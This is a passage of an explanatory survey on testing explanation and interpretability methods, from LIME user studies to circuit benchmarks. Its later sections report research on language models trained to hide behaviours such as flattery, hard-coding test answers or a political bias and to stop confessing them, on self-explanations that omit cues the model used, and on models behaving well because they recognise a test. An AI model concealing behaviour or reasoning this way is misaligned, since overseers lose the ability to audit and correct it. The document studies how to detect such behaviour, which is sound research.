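The worse of the two classifiers did better on the held-out posts. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning instead compared the classifiers using explanations of up to six words each, for up to six posts. They tended to pick the better classifier, whether the explanations came from LIME or greedy deletion. They did best with LIME and with posts chosen so that the explanations together covered many important words.

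The workers could succeed without predicting any particular output, by preferring the classifier whose highlighted words were more sensible. This works only if sensible words are also the ones that remain useful on new texts. But the explanations had to be at least partly faithful, because the workers could not have told the classifiers apart if a method had highlighted "God" and "belief" for both.

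In a second experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took about 11 minutes of work and improved its accuracy on the web pages. A third experiment used a classifier that called an animal a wolf if there was snow in the photograph. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

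### Predicting single outputs

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a classifier's individual outputs. Two shortcuts can spoil such a test. LIME's explanation of an input includes the predicted probability, which reveals the output. And if a classifier is usually right, people can predict its output by working out the correct label themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore asked only about inputs whose outputs the explanations had not revealed, and balanced them so that the classifier was wrong on half.

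The study used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people studied 16 inputs with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and made the predictions again. In counterfactual simulation, people saw an input, its output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

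The participants were 32 undergraduates with some background in computing or statistics. The texts were single sentences from film reviews, and the tabular data were census records, from which a classifier predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000. The study tested LIME, Anchors, a prototype method that shows the most similar known example, a decision boundary method that shows which edits would change the output, and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

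| Method | Film reviews (62.7% without explanations) | Census records (70.7% without explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (± 9.7) | +1.7 (± 10.1) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (± 13.3) | +5.3 (± 10.1) |
| Combination | +3.8 (± 11.1) | +0.3 (± 10.3) |

Only LIME on census records shows a clear benefit. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by kind of test instead, the prototype method also showed a clear benefit, improving counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. The two groupings involve 20 comparisons in total, so chance alone would produce about one result this strong. The margins of error are also wide enough that the study could have missed a moderate benefit on film reviews.

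Census records may suit LIME better than reviews do because every record has the same few columns, so what people learn from one record applies to the next, while most words in one review do not occur in another. Anchors had a different problem with the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", whose positive label it explained with the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word and two others, and the label became negative. The explanation covered only what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave people no basis for predicting the new label.

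People also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions.

### From word scores to prose

Some early tests of language models' explanations of their own answers used the older formats. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label 100 SST sentences and score every word from −1 to 1. For a sentence praising a film's "rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each and reported a confidence of 1.000 in the positive label. On removal scores such as comprehensiveness, ChatGPT's word scores did about as well as LIME's, though the two often disagreed. But ChatGPT's reported confidence was too coarse to measure the effect of removing a single word, so the experiment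 is better evidence of a problem with the removal scores than of good explanations.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested explanations that can be checked using the model that gave them. For example, a model rewrites a review so that its label should change, and a researcher then asks the same model, in a new conversation, to label the rewrite. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Free-form prose explanations cannot be checked this way because they do not specify a change to the input to try.

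Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, had already found a way to test prose, which is to have a reader draw out what it implies. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Their test then has three steps:

1. A language model writes related questions, such as "Can penguins fly?"
2. A reader works out which answer the explanation implies for each question, here "yes", and discards any question for which it implies nothing.
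3. The researchers put the remaining questions to the original model and compare its answers with the implied ones.

Precision is the share of an explanation's implied answers that match the model's. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives the same answer to five of those six, precision is 83%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implies an answer, because readers learn little from an explanation that applies only to near-copies of one question.

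On yes/no questions that need several steps of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

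How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more predictive.

Precision does not show how well the reader would have predicted the model's answers without the explanation. A wrong prediction may also come from a difference in background knowledge between the reader and the model. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. A reader still cannot predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because the explanation does not give the bill's weight.

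### What newer models' explanations add

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, addressed both weaknesses. They had language models predict another model's answers with and without its explanation, and calculated

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors, so the gain is 0.30.

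The questions described people from seven datasets and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. For each related question, Mayne and colleagues picked a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which kept the cases realistic and the required background knowledge the same. (CEBaB, a collection of edited restaurant reviews, provides related inputs for sentiment models.)

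The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A gain of 100% is impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6% and the highest possible was 77.8%.

Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

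An explanation can also improve predictions by conveying facts about the task rather than about the model. To separate these two effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
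| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behavior more than explanations written by a different model, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But roughly nine tenths of the improvement remained when a different model wrote the explanation, so most of the benefit does not depend on a model having special access to its own reasons.

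*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the same approach to compare attributions with written explanations. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

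| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A single word did not help prediction, even though many benchmarks score attributions word by word. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but again much of the help was not specific to the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. The advantage of reasoning over explanations given after the answer also depends on the task, since Chen and colleagues found no clear difference on general-knowledge questions.

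### People and their stand-ins

In most of these recent studies, a language model makes the predictions because people are slow and expensive. The instructions have to discourage it from working out the correct answer and using that as its prediction. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells the predicting model that the other model makes mistakes and that it should focus on what the other model seems to understand.

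Results from language models may not apply to people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that make users much more confident but hardly more accurate may leave them worse off than no explanation.

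Language models in the same study seemed to benefit much more, with average gains of 15 to 16 points for the stronger model and 30 to 32 for the weaker one. But they could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. On questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time. A high simulatability score from language models is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

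The results also depended on the choice of related questions. People gained 6 points when the new question added background facts, but lost 2 points on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. Their comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that clearly applied to the new question, but sometimes misled people with a persuasive, irrelevant detail.

### Checking for a reason that is already known

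A complementary test checks whether an explanation mentions a known reason for the model's answer. A researcher adds a cue to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and finds the questions on which this changes the model's answer to B. If the explanation for one of these answers doesn't mention the professor, it has omitted a reason. Because the cue is in the prompt rather than the training data, the test works on models that outsiders cannot retrain. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such cues in only 25% of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

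Mayne and colleagues expect this test to become less informative, because such cues change newer models' answers less often. If a cue changes only 2% of a model's answers, a researcher needs 5,000 questions to find 100 changed answers. Results on cues may also be a poor guide to how well explanations capture other reasons for a model's answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints and by 2 points on more general questions.

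Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for reasons that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's answers to real users' prompts for odd behaviour, then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

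The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. They did not let Opus edit the prompt or the model's internals, since it would then be running the experiment rather than predicting the result. Opus did no better with any of three tools that describe a model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions often included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

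They also trained Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) to write explanations like those CHIVE had found. On prompts with added cues, which were not part of this training, its accuracy at attributing answers to the cue rose from 59% to 68%. Opus scored 64% from reading the same conversations. A model with 8 billion parameters did not improve. On new behaviours from CHIVE, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

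In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data. This seems to conflict with the advantage from self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported, but that advantage was only 2 to 4 points and concerned explanations that models wrote without special training.

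Tables allow a similar check across a whole set of decisions. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) asked nine language models to make predictions from 15 datasets in areas such as health and finance, and to rank the columns by importance. They compared these rankings with how much the predictions depended on each column. The rankings were often wrong, even for models that predicted accurately, and only a few models were both accurate and faithful.

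A mismatch can occur even when the explanation is correct. Removing one of two columns that carry much the same information may change few predictions even if the model relied on that column, as with the three opinion words in the "superb" film review.

### Self-consistency or inner workings

All these tests compare a model's outputs with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that they therefore measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness to the model's inner workings. Suppose a classifier labels restaurant reviews positive whenever they contain "great", but according to its explanations, it weighs the food against the service. If both rules give the same label for every review in the test, the explanations pass even though they are false.

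Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to score how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. They present it as a finer measure of self-consistency, not as a solution. Mayne and colleagues point out that it assumes the scores should match when an explanation is faithful. This is doubtful because an explanation that mentions the drinks has to depend on the word "drinks" even if the answer did not.

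*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also considers the existing faithfulness tests, including Parcalabescu and Frank's, unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. One complication is that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy, so the model may behave differently than it does when people use it without explanations.

One reply is to accept the narrower claim that explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs, much as LIME fits its surrogate to the model's outputs. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation. That is enough for the tenant, who wants to know what the chatbot would say about another lease. But an engineer may need to know whether a model behaved well only because it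 had recognised a test, and no edit to the prompt may be able to settle that. Karvonen and colleagues argue that methods that fail when researchers can check the answer deserve less trust when researchers can't.

Another approach is to edit facts stored in a model so that researchers know which of two explanations is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava did this in 2025 with Causal Diagnosticity, a framework for grading faithfulness tests. For example, if an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and therefore says the tower is in Italy, an explanation that cites Rome is faithful and one that cites Milan is not, although both support the answer. A test is counted as correct when it scores the faithful explanation higher, so guessing would succeed half the time.

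The tests' results varied by task and model. The best test overall replaces a model's written reasoning with meaningless filler and checks whether the answer changes. Tests that return a graded score generally did better than pass-or-fail tests, but they were sensitive to noise. The framework depends on the edits working as intended, because a model that still uses the original fact may have reasons that neither explanation mentions.

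## Harder benchmarks with a known right answer

Longer or more technical texts do not make a better test by themselves. ERASER's reports of clinical trials were both, but the classifier did so badly on them that most explanation scores were close to random. A harder benchmark needs four things:

- a model that can do the task
- an answer that a fixed list of words cannot supply
- evidence of what the model relied on that comes from neither the explanation method nor people's reading of the text
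- a baseline, such as random scores, that shows how much a method could achieve by luck.

The evidence is the hardest of these to get. Researchers can change the text or the inside of the model and measure the effect. They can also build or train the model so they know one of its reasons in advance, as with planted cues and the edited facts in Causal Diagnosticity.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

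In "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the word "excellent" praises both the food and the decor, so its score in a heat map does not show how much the food affected the model's output. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) therefore tests concept-based explanations, which estimate how much an idea such as food quality affects the output.

Crowd workers rewrote 2,299 reviews from the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. Each rewrite was meant to change the verdict on food, service, ambiance or noise to positive, negative or unmentioned, and nothing else. Five workers then labelled every text, and in 99% of the rewrites the majority saw the intended change. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts.

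The correct answer is the difference between a model's outputs for two versions of a review. Suppose a classifier gives the original a 90% chance of being positive and the version with terrible lobster a 30% chance. The true effect is a fall of 0.6 for "positive" and a rise of 0.6 for "negative". An explanation that predicts a fall and a rise of 0.3 has the right direction but half the true size. CEBaB scores direction and size separately, and also scores them together as the distance between the predicted and true changes, which is 0.42 here.

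The edits had sensible effects on a BERT trained to predict star ratings. When the food went from bad to good, the model's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.84 in the workers' own ratings. The same change in service raised the model's predictions by an average of 1.42 stars and the workers' ratings by 0.98.

Almost every published explanation method in the comparison did worse than a simple matching baseline, which finds another real review with the same verdicts as the rewritten one and takes the difference between the model's outputs. Only two other methods, INLP and S-Learner, had or tied for the best result on any of the three scores. The comparison was uneven, however, because the baseline used information about which aspect was changing and in which direction, as well as a classifier's estimates of the other aspects. Several other methods, including a version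 of SHAP for concepts, had none of this information.

The human edits are also imprecise. The share of text rewritten clustered around 28% and 77%, so some measured effects may come from unintended changes.

### Simulated job applicants and patients

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test beyond restaurants and uses a simulation instead of human editors. Its texts, which average 311 to 351 words, are personal statements by job applicants, forum posts about medical symptoms, and interviews with nurses at risk of violence at work. Each text starts as a set of at least eight concepts, with equations for how they influence one another. In the job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality rating.

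GPT-4o writes the text from these concepts, a story template and some facts about a fictional author. To produce the altered version, the researchers change one concept and recalculate everything that depends on it, keeping the template, the author and the random noise in the equations fixed. GPT-4o then writes the text again with its own randomness switched off.

They tested explanations of five models. They fine-tuned three of them on the data (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen) and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The first score below is the error in the predicted effect. The second is how often an explanation correctly orders the effects of two changes, where guessing would be right about half the time.

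| Method | Error (lower is better) | Correct order (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence vectors | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching again did best, while rewriting and erasing did no better than guessing the order. On CEBaB, rewriting by a language model had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits in CEBaB's answer key, so a method may score well there partly because its edits resemble human ones.

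Even the best method, which uses matching, made a mistake that could lead an employer to miss racial bias. The three concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants were work experience, education and race, but the method listed education, work experience and age. Its error was much lower for DeBERTa (0.16) than for GPT-4o (0.48), perhaps because the fine-tuned model it uses for matching resembles DeBERTa.

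LIBERTy's answer key is also ambiguous. Changing an applicant's gender can change the simulated education. A model that reads only the education will then give a different rating, and the key attributes the difference to gender. This correctly describes what would happen to a different applicant in the simulated world, but not which part of the text the model relied on.

The texts are also synthetic, which is why Toker and colleagues call their answer key "silver" rather than "gold". They argue that such data is less artificial than it used to be, because language models now write a growing share of real text. GPT-4o, which wrote the texts, was also one of the models tested.

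### Networks built around a known program

Some explanations identify parts of a model instead of words or concepts. A circuit is the set of internal parts and connections that carries out a task. Several methods search for circuits automatically, but nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers whose circuits they had specified.

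An existing tool, Tracr, translates short programs into transformers, but most of the weights in these transformers are zero. Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to copy the programs' internal steps. For example, a program that computes 3x + 2 outputs 5 when x = 1. If the part of the network that holds 3x is given the value it would have for x = 4, the output should become 14, and training penalizes the network if it does not. Training also penalizes the network if swapping a value anywhere outside the circuit changes the output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the circuit did some of the computation.

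The score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see whether they matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison of the two on a handful of tasks was inconclusive. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, did poorly in its basic form but about as well as ACDC when combined with integrated gradients.

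How the networks were made may partly explain this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Small gradients would put gradient methods at a disadvantage they might not have in an ordinary model.

To check realism, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on three networks for the same task: one from Tracr, one of their own, and one trained in the normal way. Their networks behaved more like the normal ones than Tracr's did. But each of their networks contains only one small algorithm, and the one for a language task has only six layers. They accept that results may not carry over to large models, but argue that the benchmark is still useful because a method that fails on such simple networks will not be faithful on the largest language models.

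### Finding the working parts of ordinary language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (the study of the algorithms inside neural networks), provide a way to check that argument. They tested circuit-finding methods on one built network and four ordinary models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are:

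- completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer in the prompt
- answering multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

MIB tests a model only on tasks it can do. GPT-2 Small answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so MIB leaves it out of that task.

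To test a circuit, MIB replaces the values in the rest of the model with those from an altered input, such as the same sentence with different names. The model really does produce each of these values on some input, which avoids one problem with deleting words or setting numbers to zero. The share of the model's behaviour that the circuit retains is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

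where m is how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the answer to the altered input. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 when every part has been replaced and 3 for the circuit, f is 0.8. The main score measures the gap between f and 1 across circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so 0 is perfect.

| Method | Built network (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Llama, arithmetic (lower is better) | Llama, harder science questions (lower is better) |
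|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Exact patching replaces the value on one connection at a time and measures the result, which attribution patching only estimates. It did worse than random on the built network but had the best score on GPT-2. Failing on a small built network therefore does not prove that a method will fail on an ordinary model. The comparison is imperfect, because the two columns use different scores and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. Exact patching can also miss connections that matter only in combination, a weakness it shares with deleting words one at a time.

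A method that does well on a built network can still fail on ordinary models. Information flow routes, which compares internal vectors without intervening on anything, did as well as attribution patching on the built network. On the ordinary models it was far behind, and it did slightly worse than random in three of eleven combinations of model and task.

The second half of MIB tests whether a method can locate a particular piece of information in a model. For example, 17 + 25 carries a one from the units to the tens, while 30 + 47 carries nothing. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying that value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that give the expected output.

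Distributed alignment search, which learns what to swap from examples of the expected outputs, did best. When it was used to find the position of the correct option in Llama's colour questions, 77% of its swaps worked, averaged over layers, compared with 66% for individual numbers selected from the model's hidden vectors and 58% for features selected from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Across the tasks, these features were generally no better than the raw numbers, although sparse autoencoders had become one of the field's most popular tools.

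Every method did badly on the carry. The best average for Llama was 54%, and the results for Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not store a carry. This part of MIB has no independently known right answer, since the researchers guess how the model solves the task and then look for parts of the model that match that guess. A low score can mean that the method failed or that the guess was wrong.

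A high score can also mislead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. One team added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search and raised the average score for finding a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible search may find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't use. One way to check would be to run the same search on a model that cannot do the task.

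The competition drew only four teams. One team got the best circuit-finding results on a second score, which rewards parts that help the model do the task, by averaging several methods, but it submitted results only for the two smallest models. Arad and colleagues do not know whether gaps like this are due to how much compute the methods need or just to the teams' limited access to hardware.

### SHAP scores for a model's internal features

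Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small and SST-2 to study whether SHAP can identify which sparse-autoencoder features matter. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from features in the seventh layer. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

The answer key records how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted when each of 116 features was increased on its own. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and these shifts.

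| Score | Linear probe: size of effect | Linear probe: direction | Neural probe: size of effect | Neural probe: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | not applicable |

SHAP gave some indication of which features had large effects, but not of whether they pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". For the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the interventions. Agreement between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

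These SHAP scores are averages over 2,000 sentences. Scores for individual sentences were better on the direction of the effect, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among the features active in a sentence, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores were better on the size of the effect with the neural probe. Neither kind of score is reliable, and the choice between them depends on what the user wants to know.

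However, the study doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates. SHAP's scores are exact for a linear probe, so the weak agreement there must have another cause. A likely cause is that SHAP explained the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2, which may not use the same features to predict the next word. The measure of GPT-2's preference was also rough. When the researchers deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the preference moved in the expected direction in just 77% of cases. Testing SHAP would require changing features and measuring the probe's output, but an engineer who wants to understand GPT-2 needs the comparison that Xie and Al-Moubayed made.

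### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Engineers usually face a more open problem than any of these tests, because they have no list of concepts or features to rank. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) imitates this situation with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or hard-coding the expected answers to software tests. An investigator has to identify the behaviour.

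Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. The milder version of this training used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also penalized confessions. All the models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

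The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent that could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. One of ten guesses at common faults will sometimes be right by chance, so the useful comparison is with the same agent without the tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
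| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening words the tool supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

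The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. Tools that do were useful mainly for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. For these models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, nine of twelve tools lowered the agent's success rate compared with using no tool, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

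One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. Without tools, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. With sparse-autoencoder features, some of which concerned regulation and AI governance, it succeeded in 8. An activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words, raised the number of successes to 14, and two of the text-based tools with a helper raised it to 15.

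Agents often failed even when a tool gave them good evidence. For the model that hard-coded answers to software tests, the features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can do well when researchers judge its output directly but still not help an investigator. The gap may shrink with more capable investigators, so these success rates describe the tools only in combination with this agent.

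### Are such benchmarks worth the trouble?

One objection is that planted behaviours are unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how well interpretability methods work on such models depends strongly on how researchers trained the models. A good result with one training recipe may therefore be due more to the recipe than to the method.

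Sheshadri and colleagues respond by using several recipes and staying uncertain about which best resembles a future model. Another approach is to look for behaviours that nobody planted, as Karvonen and colleagues did with CHIVE. None of the three internal tools helped there. This fits the suspicion that planted behaviours make such tools look better than they are, but does not prove it, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from naming a hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether benefits measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

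*Pando* (2026) points out that AuditBench does not limit how many questions the investigator can ask, so the investigator can often get the hidden information directly from the model. This makes it hard to isolate what an internal tool contributes. *Pando* hides a decision rule instead of a fact and varies how the model learns to explain itself. AuditBench is more useful to someone auditing a real model, who can question it freely and needs to know whether a tool adds anything to that, while *Pando* suits researchers who are still developing a tool and need to know whether it reads anything from the model's internals.

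Cost is a more practical obstacle. AuditBench's main comparison ran 16 investigations for each combination of 56 models and 13 set-ups, or 11,648 in total. The investigator alone generated 25,000 tokens per investigation, or about 290 million overall. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and agent, so other groups can skip the training but still have to pay for the investigations.

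*How to train your model organism* (2026) repeats the tests from *The Model Organism Lottery* with a score that takes less work to produce. A language model uses an activation oracle to describe a model's internal activity, and a judge, also a language model, rates how relevant the description is to the planted behaviour. The score covers only the description, so it does not show whether an investigator who can also question the model would name the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* published its results as graphs without full tables, so the later paper had to produce its own numbers for comparison.

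It makes sense to run simple tests first, because they already catch broken methods and their failures are easier to interpret. When a method fails to find the carry in Gemma, by contrast, the method, the hypothesis or the choice of layer could be at fault. Harder benchmarks are still worth running, because no test on a linear classifier could have revealed that an agent with the right clue about programming contests would keep asking about puzzles.
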